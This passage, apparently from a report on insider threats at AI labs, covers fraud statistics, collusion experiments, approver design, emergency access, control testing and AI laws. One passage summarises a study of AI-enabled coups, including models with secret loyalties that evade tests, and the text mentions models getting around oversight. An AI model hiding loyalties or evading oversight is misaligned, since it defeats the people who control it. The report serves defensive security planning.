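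The promise should cover describing the danger and saying where to find the evidence, but not removing files. If Farid believes someone deleted a bad test result, he can give the evaluator the date and the name of the test, and Dmitri can send the original log entry to the committee. Farid then doesn't have to copy anything, so the lab can't dismiss him for taking files.

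## Which control failures recur across documented insider incidents

Individual cases such as Barings and Ubiquiti show that a control can fail, but not how often. A lab that can't fix everything at once needs some idea of which failures are common. Four collections of cases give some indication, although none is about AI labs.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE used 2,402 of the 10,276 responses, accepting only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

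Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers security incidents from the year to October 2025, gathered from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, insurers and police forces. It includes 1,141 incidents of "privilege misuse", in which insiders misuse legitimate access, and 766 of these were confirmed data breaches.

CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders for more than twenty years. Its research on sabotage began with 49 incidents that it examined with the US Secret Service. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* draws on its collected cases and recommends both separation of duties and least privilege.

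*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so the guide is good evidence of how controls fail but not of how often they do.

### Missing controls and overridden controls

ACFE asked each examiner for the main weakness behind the fraud. In response, 33% cited a lack of internal controls, 19% an override of existing controls, 18% a lack of management review, and only 4% a lack of independent checks or audits.

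Missing controls were the most common answer whether the culprit was an ordinary employee, a manager or an executive, which supports establishing basic controls first. But the survey doesn't show how often combined duties were to blame, because ACFE has no separate category for them. An examiner looking at Leeson's two jobs at Barings could reasonably have chosen missing controls, missing review or missing independent checks.

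Overrides were about equally common at every level of seniority, at 19% or 20% of cases. But frauds by owners and executives, which made up 16% of the total, caused a median loss of $475,000 and lasted a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. A lab that exempts its executives from a control is therefore exempting the group whose misuse would probably do the most damage and last longest.

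Organizations that monitored their data for signs of fraud had median losses 53% lower than those that did not, and those that ran surprise audits had median losses 50% lower. Fewer than half of the victims had either control. These are only correlations, and a company that runs surprise audits probably has other good controls too.

### Insiders who act together

Separation of duties depends on an insider having trouble finding an accomplice. ACFE's figures look discouraging on this point.

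| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. An outside accomplice can buy stolen model weights but can't approve their export, so these figures don't show that two-person rules fail half the time. Peter Williams, for example, had a buyer in Russia, but no published account suggests that he needed a colleague's help to steal Trenchant's exploits.

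ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get past controls together. Alternatively, controls may have stopped the smaller frauds, leaving only those worth the risk of recruiting someone. The survey data fit both explanations, but either way, a lab should expect the rare theft that gets past dual authorization to be serious.

Bunn and Sagan cite an older RAND database of crimes in which conspiracies of insiders made up only about 10% of cases. In the same database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded, non-nuclear facilities. At the hypothetical lab, the guards' share of thefts is a reason to check the permissions of Elif, who reads the security alerts, as carefully as those of Boris, who runs the storage.

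Managers tend to dismiss the possibility that insiders will work together. When researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

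Criminals can also coerce two people into acting together. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. The thieves took both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule didn't prevent the theft because both managers cooperated, as the rule required. For exports of model weights, a fixed delay like the one RAND proposes for software changes would be a useful addition to a two-person rule.

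Blackmail is an easier way to coerce an employee than kidnapping. One of Verizon's contributors monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened compromising material on them, such as extremist or exploitative content. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would have about ten people whom an outsider could blackmail.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of CERT, quoted by Bunn and Sagan, found that 97% of the saboteurs they studied had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. In ACFE's survey, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, most often living beyond their means.

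Insiders are harder to spot than these figures suggest. Suppose five people at a lab of 5,000 are planning sabotage, and one employee in ten worries a colleague in a given year. Even if all five are among those 500, 99% of the group is not planning sabotage. Investigating all 500 would be unfair and would discourage people from reporting concerns.

CERT also found that in 92% of the sabotage cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion, transfer or dispute. The personnel department already knows about most of these events, so a lab can review someone's permissions on the day of a demotion without having to judge their character.

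Bunn and Sagan also explain why organizations can fail to act on severe warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had openly defended suicide bombers for years, yet his formal evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and his colleagues knew that he would soon move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had written to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring his messages.

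Separation of duties can itself cause that misunderstanding. When a lab assigns logs, alerts and investigations to different people, one person can't hide misuse as easily, but they are all more likely to assume that someone else is handling a warning. Each alert should therefore have one named owner until another person agrees to take it over.

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking them promptly. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider would have known in advance that the guards were slow to check alarms.

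Insiders can also use a security system to learn whether anyone suspects them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official convicted of espionage in 2001, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name. The saboteurs CERT studied often created ways into their employers' systems without the employers' knowledge.

### Convenience and resignations

Privilege misuse accounted for about 3.4% of the 22,624 breaches in Verizon's data, down from 7% in the previous year's edition and 8% in the one before. This doesn't establish that insiders are behaving better, because the share can also fall when outside attacks increase. Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in its contributors and in their ability to detect insiders.

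Convenience was a motive in 60% of these breaches, money in 33% and espionage in 4%. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account in order to work from home. Giving the employee an approved way to work from home would do more to prevent this than separation of duties.

Insiders who take data for money often want it for their next employer or a business of their own. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data when they resign or are about to leave, and says this check has caught numerous breaches. Such a review might have led Google to Ding's earlier uploads when he resigned, if it had gone back far enough.

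### The recording device at OpenAI

An insider can also steal information without using any computer permission. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Federal prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Officials said the aim was to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

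Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes the prosecutors' evidence. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it, hidden in toilet paper, about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted.

Security cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. Prosecutors allege that he went in on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, ID and a similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he had used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recording device.

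By mid-October, prosecutors had filed a criminal complaint but had not proved the charge in court. The defense asked the public to withhold judgment, and the law presumes Alfozan innocent.

If the allegations are true, splitting system permissions would not have stopped him, because overhearing a meeting doesn't require a storage credential or a second approval. The useful controls would have been physical, such as a lock that admits only people invited to the room and regular searches for devices. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Restricting who can see executives' calendars would fit that advice and make it harder to choose which room to bug and when.

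Independent records may still have helped OpenAI identify a suspect. The reported evidence includes camera footage and query history, neither of which an engineer could normally edit.

### Fourteen incidents compared

The large collections don't record most of the failures that matter for separating duties at a lab, such as whether the suspect could edit the logs, so a closer comparison has to use individual incidents. The table includes the OpenAI recording case, the cases from earlier sections, and a case at Twitter. Prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of passing private information about users to Saudi officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, on several counts in August 2022.

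"Established" means a court case or official inquiry supports the point, or the organization admitted its own failure. "Alleged" means the point rests on an unproven claim by someone with an interest in the matter, such as a company blaming an employee. A question mark means unknown, and covers both failures that probably didn't happen and failures nobody has reported on.

| Incident | One person held conflicting duties | Access outlived its need | Logs could be altered or were unread | Review was bypassed | Suspect influenced the inquiry | Vendor's access went unseen | Warnings were ignored |
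|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Established | ? | Established | Established | ? | ? | Established |
| Twitter | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Ubiquiti (Sharp) | Established | ? | Established | ? | Established | ? | ? |
| Google (Ding) | ? | ? | Established | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Trenchant (Williams) | ? | ? | ? | ? | Established | ? | ? |
| ByteDance intern | ? | ? | ? | Alleged | ? | ? | ? |
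| OpenAI, 2024 dismissal | Alleged | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Grok, February 2025 | Alleged | ? | ? | Alleged | ? | ? | ? |
| Grok, May 2025 | Alleged | ? | ? | Alleged | ? | ? | ? |
| xAI (Li) | ? | ? | Alleged | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | ? | ? | Established | ? | ? | Established | ? |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Established | ? |
| OpenAI, 2026 dismissals | Alleged | Alleged | ? | Alleged | ? | ? | Alleged |
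| OpenAI conference room | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **Count with allegations** | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Count without allegations** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some of these ratings need explaining. Barings counts as a bypassed review because London sent money without checking the requests. Google had records of Ding's uploads, but nobody searched them for more than a year. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a setting had disabled recording of flagged conversations. The two Grok rows count as conflicting duties because one person could apparently both write a prompt and deploy it.

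The table includes the dismissals at OpenAI because they involve disputed handling of information, though no one has established misuse. Their ratings combine claims from both sides. For 2026, for example, OpenAI alleges the bypassed review and Wang claims there was leftover access.

Conflicting duties are the most common failure when allegations are included, appearing in six of 14 incidents. Alterable or unread logs and bypassed reviews follow with five each. When allegations are excluded, alterable or unread logs are the most common failure, with four incidents. Conflicting duties drop to two, bypassed reviews to one, ignored warnings from two to one, and leftover access from one to zero. Influenced inquiries and unseen vendor access stay at two each.

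Log failures are the best-supported pattern. In both established cases of conflicting duties, Barings and Ubiquiti, one of the duties was control of the records. This is another reason to make the log keeper independent first.

The evidence on bypassed reviews is much weaker than the first count suggests. All four allegations come from companies describing their own staff's actions, and two come from xAI. These accounts may be true, but a lab shouldn't rank its priorities based on them alone.

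Leftover access isn't established in any of the cases, though it was Boris's problem at the hypothetical lab. This is probably because prosecutors have to prove that someone took the files, and have less reason to explain why an old permission still worked. A lab shouldn't treat the lack of established cases as evidence that leftover access is rare or harmless.

Small changes in the coding rules also change the counts. Treating Williams's authority over the investigator as a conflicting duty would raise the established cases of conflicting duties from two to three. Excluding Anthropic's admissions about itself would reduce cases of unseen vendor access to zero and log failures to three. With either change, log failures would still be the most common failure or tied for most common.

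### Biases in the evidence

Of the 98 cells that rate an incident, 75 are marked unknown. Much of the missing information would never appear in a news report or an indictment, and companies have little reason to publish a full list of the controls that failed.

Every collection of incidents also omits insiders whom nobody noticed. ACFE found that 43% of frauds were detected through a tip, and Anthropic also learned of the misuse of Mythos Preview from a tip. An insider who works alone, tells nobody and takes only copies is much less likely to appear in the data.

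This bias probably makes the table undercount log failures relative to bypassed reviews. A bypassed review of a public chatbot is hard to hide, as with the Grok changes, whose effects users saw almost immediately. An insider who erases the logs may leave no case to document. Sharp might not be in the table if an internet outage at his home had not helped to expose him.

Controls that work are missing from the data for a different reason. If Amara refuses a suspicious export, or Boris doesn't attempt one because he would need her approval, there is no theft to investigate, so the table can't show how many incidents separation of duties has prevented.

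The 14 incidents also can't show how much a control failure increases the risk, because that requires a comparison with organizations that had no incident. Counting allegations, 43% of the incidents involved conflicting duties. That share would be surprisingly low if 90% of all companies let someone hold conflicting duties, but strong evidence of danger if only 5% did. Nobody has published the percentage of AI labs that do.

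Only the two Anthropic cases in the table involve people using models without the intended controls. The Grok and ByteDance cases involve changes to a model or its training, and no incident involves an insider copying model weights. The argument for splitting storage credentials therefore relies on reasoning about what one person could do and on comparisons with other valuable files, the closest being Trenchant's exploits.

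Labs could improve this evidence by sharing accounts of incidents and near misses. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators already do this for safety. A plant that has an accident analyzes the cause and passes the lessons to other plants. They found no comparable practice for nuclear security and recommended creating one. An AI lab that blocked an export could report which permissions the requester held and which check stopped the request, without naming the person or the model. Reports of blocked attempts would be especially valuable because court cases and breach surveys leave out the cases where controls worked.

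## When a second approver fails, and how to test the split

To learn whether its second approval works, a lab has to watch its own records for signs of failure and test the controls directly, because it can't learn this from other companies' incidents.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The requester and the approver agree to misuse the access | The same two people keep approving each other's requests, or someone withdraws a request and resubmits it when a friend is on duty |
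| Routine approval | The approver stops reading | Approvals take seconds, and the approver refuses almost nothing |
| Override | A senior person skips the process or reverses a refusal | Exceptions cluster around a few executives, or a refused request passes the next day unchanged |
| Emergency access that becomes normal | Staff use the emergency procedure to avoid waiting | The same people use it every week, and their access stays open for days |

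Collusion is the hardest of these to detect, because two careful colluders leave the same record as a proper approval. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments in which people earn money by being dishonest together.

### Experiments with dishonest pairs

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether people lie more in pairs than alone. Of the 316 students they recruited in Germany, 280 played a dice game in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in a number. The second player saw that number, rolled in private and typed in another. In the main version, if the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise they earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

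| Version of the game | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| Honest play, in theory | 16.7% |
| Pairs, both paid the value of the match | 81.5% |
| One person playing both roles | 54.9% |
| Pairs, second player paid €1 for any match | 61% |
| Pairs, second player paid €1 whatever happens | 41.5% |

Players also took cues from each other. In five of the 20 pairs in the main version, the first player reported a six every time, and all five partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 partners did. In a second experiment with 236 people in Britain, players again reported more matches when both profited, and doubling the payments made no difference.

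The fixed-payment result is the most useful one for a lab. An approver should gain nothing from saying yes, and Grace shares Farid's deadline, which is a reason not to rely on her alone. But even second players on fixed pay, who had nothing to gain, reported more than twice as many matches as honest play would produce, apparently to do their partners a favor.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a two-person rule more directly, with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and an official who accepted received three times the offer. The official could then grant a favor or keep the money without granting one. The favor gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together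 for ten rounds.

In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they still disagreed after a one-minute online chat, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal. Officials who decided alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

The veto should have reduced corruption. If each official had independently agreed to 25% of deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Even if partners had always made the same choice, the figure would have been 25%. Similarity between partners therefore can't explain a rate of 47%, and the officials must have changed each other's behavior. Schikora concludes that two people are better at working out that repeated favors are profitable, and that discussing profit displaces concern for the public.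 Bribers also offered pairs slightly more, but when bribes were large, pairs were more corrupt even for the same amount.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) reports a more encouraging result from a later experiment, which put the two people on the briber's side. The rule had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A lab's approvers are more like Schikora's officials, because they respond to someone else's request.

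The experiments suggest that a veto offers little protection when both people profit, stay paired for a long time and can talk in private. A lab can change all three conditions by choosing approvers who don't benefit from the request, drawing a new one each time, and having them discuss it only in the logged request. The experiments don't show how many employees would help a colleague steal model weights, since Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average and none of them risked prison.

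### Who chooses the approver

Suppose 1% of staff would misuse access if they could. Boris submits a request, and the system assigns an approver whose honesty has nothing to do with his. The chance that both of them would misuse the access is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose Boris can pick any of 19 colleagues. He needs only one willing person among them, and the chance that there is at least one is

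1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

The joint probability rises to 0.01 × 0.17, or about 0.17%, so letting the requester choose the approver makes collusion about 17 times more likely. Nobody knows what share of staff would misuse access, but the ratio barely depends on it. If the share were 0.1%, the ratio would be about 19.

The calculation assumes that Boris knows who is willing. If he has to ask around, and each honest colleague reports him half the time, his chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports him is only about 2%. An easy way to report such requests is therefore almost as valuable as a good approval system. Easy reporting helps less if the accomplice is an old friend, because Boris already knows that the friend is willing.

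A lab should assign approvers, preferably at random, because a published rota lets Boris wait for his friend's shift. If he withdraws and resubmits a request, the system has to keep the same approver. Otherwise he can keep resubmitting until he draws his friend, which would take 19 attempts on average.

Colleagues also resemble each other. If r is the correlation between two people's willingness to misuse access, and p is the share who are willing, the chance that both are willing is

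p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| How the lab picks the approver | Chance that both would misuse access |
|---|---|
| Assigned, no correlation | 0.01% |
| Assigned, correlation of 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Assigned, correlation of 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Chosen by the requester from 19 people, no correlation | 0.17% |

A correlation of 0.01 is probably too small for any lab to measure, yet it doubles the risk. A correlation of 0.1 makes the risk 11 times higher and cancels most of the benefit of assignment. Two engineers might be correlated because they are friends, share a grievance against the same manager, or have heard the same recruiter's story. The second approver should therefore be drawn from outside the requester's team whenever someone outside it understands the request, for the same reason that keyholders should have different managers.

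### Why a third approver may not help

Adding a third approver may not reduce the risk that two leave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Matthew Bunn, argued that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. American officials had rushed to add guards at these sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Each added guard might be the insider who defeats the whole system, just as each added engine on a plane increases the chance of an engine fire that brings it down. Guards may also work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch a problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organization that feels safer may take more risks. For example, a lab with four approvers might let more people keep copies of the weights.

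Sagan's point about insiders applies to approvers only under some rules. If every approver must agree, adding one doesn't create a new opportunity for misuse. But many systems accept approval from any two people in a pool. If 1% of people are willing to approve misuse, a pool of five has about a 0.1% chance of containing two of them, while a pool of 20 has a 1.7% chance. Random assignment removes this problem because neither the requester nor an accomplice can choose who approves, so the size of the pool no longer matters.

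Shirking is the more serious concern, and Bunn examined it in his reply. If each of n guards has a chance e of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changes only that reduction, to 15% or 5% of everyone's current effectiveness. The table gives the results for approvers who catch bad requests.

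| Approvers | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% | Each addition takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the percentage versions more plausible, because many sites have large guard forces and evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the others useless. He also noted that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated the argument. Insiders among the guards made security fall, and shirking made that worse, but overconfidence alone did not. The simulation held the ability to supervise guards constant as their number grew, so it shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but can't confirm them.

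Two approvers do better than one in every column of the table, but the benefit of a third depends on how much the approvers rely on each other. Two is therefore a sensible default, and a lab should add a third only if its own tests show that it catches requests the others miss. Bunn's other objection is also a reason to have enough staff. A very small group can't run a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

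### Leaders as insiders

Amara can refuse Farid without much trouble, but refusing the chief executive may end her career. An override often looks harmless, because the executive has a real deadline and trusts the person who needs access.

Bunn and Sagan advise leaders not to overrule their security professionals. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards despite a warning from her security chief, and in 1984 two of them, one a trusted favorite, killed her. Gandhi had good reasons not to judge her guards by religion, and it would be unfair to judge anyone at a lab that way. The better lesson is that a leader's personal trust in someone should not decide what that person may access.

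The leader may also be the threat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could stop one if enough of them refused. AI systems that do the same work could remove that obstacle. Its concerns are AI workforces that are loyal to one leader, models with secret loyalties that tests don't reveal, and leaders who keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

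Separation of duties addresses these dangers by keeping people in the process who can refuse. An executive who wants to train a secret loyalty into a model needs different people to write, review and deploy the change. If AI agents under the executive's control do all three, the executive no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. No such case is publicly known, and the argument rests on what future models might be able to do. But the changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 suggest that a few people can be enough to alter a model that millions use.

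Two approvers who report to the same executive provide little protection against that executive, who can pressure or replace both. Some powers therefore have to be held outside management.

| Who holds it | What they could hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Approval of executives' access to restricted models, alerts about that access, and the sole power to dismiss the security chief | Directors see little daily work, and a controlling shareholder may replace them |
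| An outside auditor | A copy of the approvals, the latest value of the log's hash chain, and the right to compare the running model with the approved one | The lab usually pays the auditor |
| A government | The power to demand records and to punish retaliation against staff | Officials may also want secret control of a powerful model |

A board's formal power can also be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board can more easily use a narrow power, such as refusing an executive access to one model, because it doesn't have to fire anyone. Governments should get information and legal powers, but no copy of the weights and no key that works alone, because Davidson and his coauthors worry about misuse by heads of state as well as company leaders.

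Executives will sometimes be right to overrule a refusal. The system can allow this through a separate override request that includes Amara's reasons and needs a director's approval. An executive should still be able to act alone to stop a model or remove someone's access.

### Emergency access

Suppose a storage system fails at 3 a.m. and Boris has to repair it before morning. Emergency access lets him skip normal approval. He enters a reason, and the system opens the affected folder for two hours. It immediately alerts Elif and the manager on call, and Dmitri's log records everything as usual. The next working day, a reviewer who took no part in the repair compares the log with the stated reason.

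The procedure should never allow anyone to delete logs or export weights alone. A broken server can justify urgent repairs, but hardly any emergency requires another full copy of the weights before a second person can answer the phone.

Emergency access usually becomes normal because the ordinary route is slow. If approval takes six hours and the emergency button takes a minute, people with deadlines will use the button when there is no emergency. If each use takes half an hour to review, two uses a month take the reviewer one hour, but 40 take 20 hours, and by then the reviewer probably stops reading. One person can then open almost anything without a second approval.

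If engineers use emergency access for the same task three times in a month, the lab should create an ordinary permission for that task, with a narrow scope and a quick approver, because warning staff doesn't fix a slow approval process. The lab should also end emergency access when its time runs out, even if the repair is unfinished, and make the engineer ask again.

### Delay and small teams

Most of the staff time lost to a second approval is spent waiting. Suppose a large lab handles 200 requests a week for restricted models, and an approver spends ten minutes reading each one. That takes about 33 hours a week, slightly less than one full-time job. If each requester waits four hours and loses a quarter of that time, the lab loses another 200 hours a week, or five full-time jobs.

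A larger pool of approvers shortens the wait, and random assignment makes the larger pool safe. The lab can also reserve long waits for the requests where they matter most. Exports of weights are rare, so waiting a day for each one delays little work. The line manager's approval should be enough for requests to query an ordinary internal model, which are common.

Finding an independent second approver is harder in small teams. If only Boris and two others understand the storage system, the other two must approve everything he does. The three are probably close, so if one is dishonest, the others are more likely to be too, and each depends on the others to approve quickly. Someone from outside the team could give the second approval instead. That person may not be able to judge whether a repair script is correct, but can check that the file, the destination and the number of copies match the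 request.

For technical work that no one at the lab outside the team can judge, the lab can let one teammate approve it and pay an outside specialist to examine a random sample each month. This is weaker than prevention, because a thief may be gone before the review, but it is still much better than a second signature from someone who never refuses the requester.

### Five measures

A lab can check its controls with five measures. The warning levels below are judgments, and a lab should adjust them once it has its own data.

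| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| People with conflicting permissions | Add up every account's permissions each week, including groups, service accounts and agents | Anyone who holds an incompatible pair |
| Trial requests wrongly approved | Submit harmless requests that the written rules forbid | More than one in 20 |
| Time to remove a leaver's access | Count from the end of employment until the last credential stops working | Any credential still working after a day |
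| Share of requests refused | Compare approvers, and compare executives' requests with everyone else's | No refusals in several hundred requests, or none for executives |
| Age of emergency grants | List every open grant and when it began | Any grant past its time limit |

The query for conflicting permissions is the easiest test to run, but it doesn't show whether the software enforces the rules, so testers should also try the forbidden actions. A test account with Boris's permissions could try to delete a harmless log entry, approve its own request and export a dummy file with one approval. All three attempts should fail and set off an alert.

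The lab should report the longest time that anyone's access stayed open after they left, because an average can hide a long delay. Suppose 40 people leave in a quarter, and the lab closes 39 of their accounts in 20 minutes, but one person's API key works for another 47 days. The average is about 1.2 days, which looks tolerable. The lab should find the slowest case by trying old credentials, because the personnel database may record access as closed when it isn't.

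An approver who refuses nothing may not be reading the requests, or may have careful colleagues who send only good ones. Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because an approver could meet it by rejecting good requests. Trial requests that should be refused settle whether the approver is reading. One might be for a helpful-only model, with no experiment named, and another might be for permission to export weights when the stated task only requires queries. If the approver accepts a trial request, the system opens a dummy file.

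Bunn recommends that independent teams design the exercises that test guards, because a guard force is unlikely to take its own weaknesses seriously. He also notes that tests are less realistic when defenders know about them. At a lab, testers who report to the board should send trial requests at random times, mixed with real ones. One director and the investigator should know about the trials, so that a trial doesn't start a real inquiry.

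A few trials are weak evidence that an approver is reliable. An approver who wrongly approves 14% of bad requests would still refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time. After 60 refusals in a row, the lab can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

Trials can also show whether two approvers work independently. Suppose Henrik and Amara receive the same 20 trials, and Henrik wrongly approves four and Amara eight. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly approve the same one or two trials (20 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.6). If Amara also approves all four that Henrik wrongly approved, she has caught nothing that he missed. That would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so she is probably copying his decisions. The lab could hide his answer from her until she has given her own.

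Testing for collusion is more delicate. A tester could ask an approver to "just sign this one" and see whether the approver reports it. The test is realistic, but employees who suspect each other of being testers may stop asking for legitimate help. A reasonable compromise is to tell all staff that such tests happen, report only group results, and punish nobody for failing.

### What the laws require

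California and New York require large AI developers to describe their controls but largely let them choose which ones. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. Developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance practices and how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Mayer Brown (2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must also implement and comply with their frameworks.

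If a lab's framework promised that two people would approve every export, keeping that promise would therefore become a legal duty. An honest lab could use this to bind its future managers, but a cautious lawyer would have reason to write "appropriate access controls" instead. A lab could satisfy the law without using any of the five measures.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so the public can't compare them with what the company says elsewhere. According to the same analysis, amendments removed contractors, among others, from the bill's whistleblower protections. A contractor who saw a colleague misuse a model, as happened with Mythos Preview, would take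 a greater legal risk by reporting it than an employee protected by SB 53.

The rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. If Boris copied the weights and the lab caught him before anyone was hurt, the theft alone would probably not count, even though other labs could learn most from this kind of incident.

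New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the Act uses the same wording about internal parties. The Act also requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

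The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific about insiders. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, training in recognizing insider threats, and limits on how many people have direct access. Signatories must also report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been injured.

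The code comes closest to separation of duties in its rules on management, which assign separate responsibilities for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of the most serious risks. Assurance means checking that the risk controls work and reporting to the body that supervises management. A lab could assign the trial requests and the weekly permissions query to the people responsible for assurance.

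Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who reads only the lab's policy and organization chart would miss Boris. To find him, the auditor needs to choose the query and a few forbidden requests without telling management in advance, then run the query on the real accounts and submit the requests.
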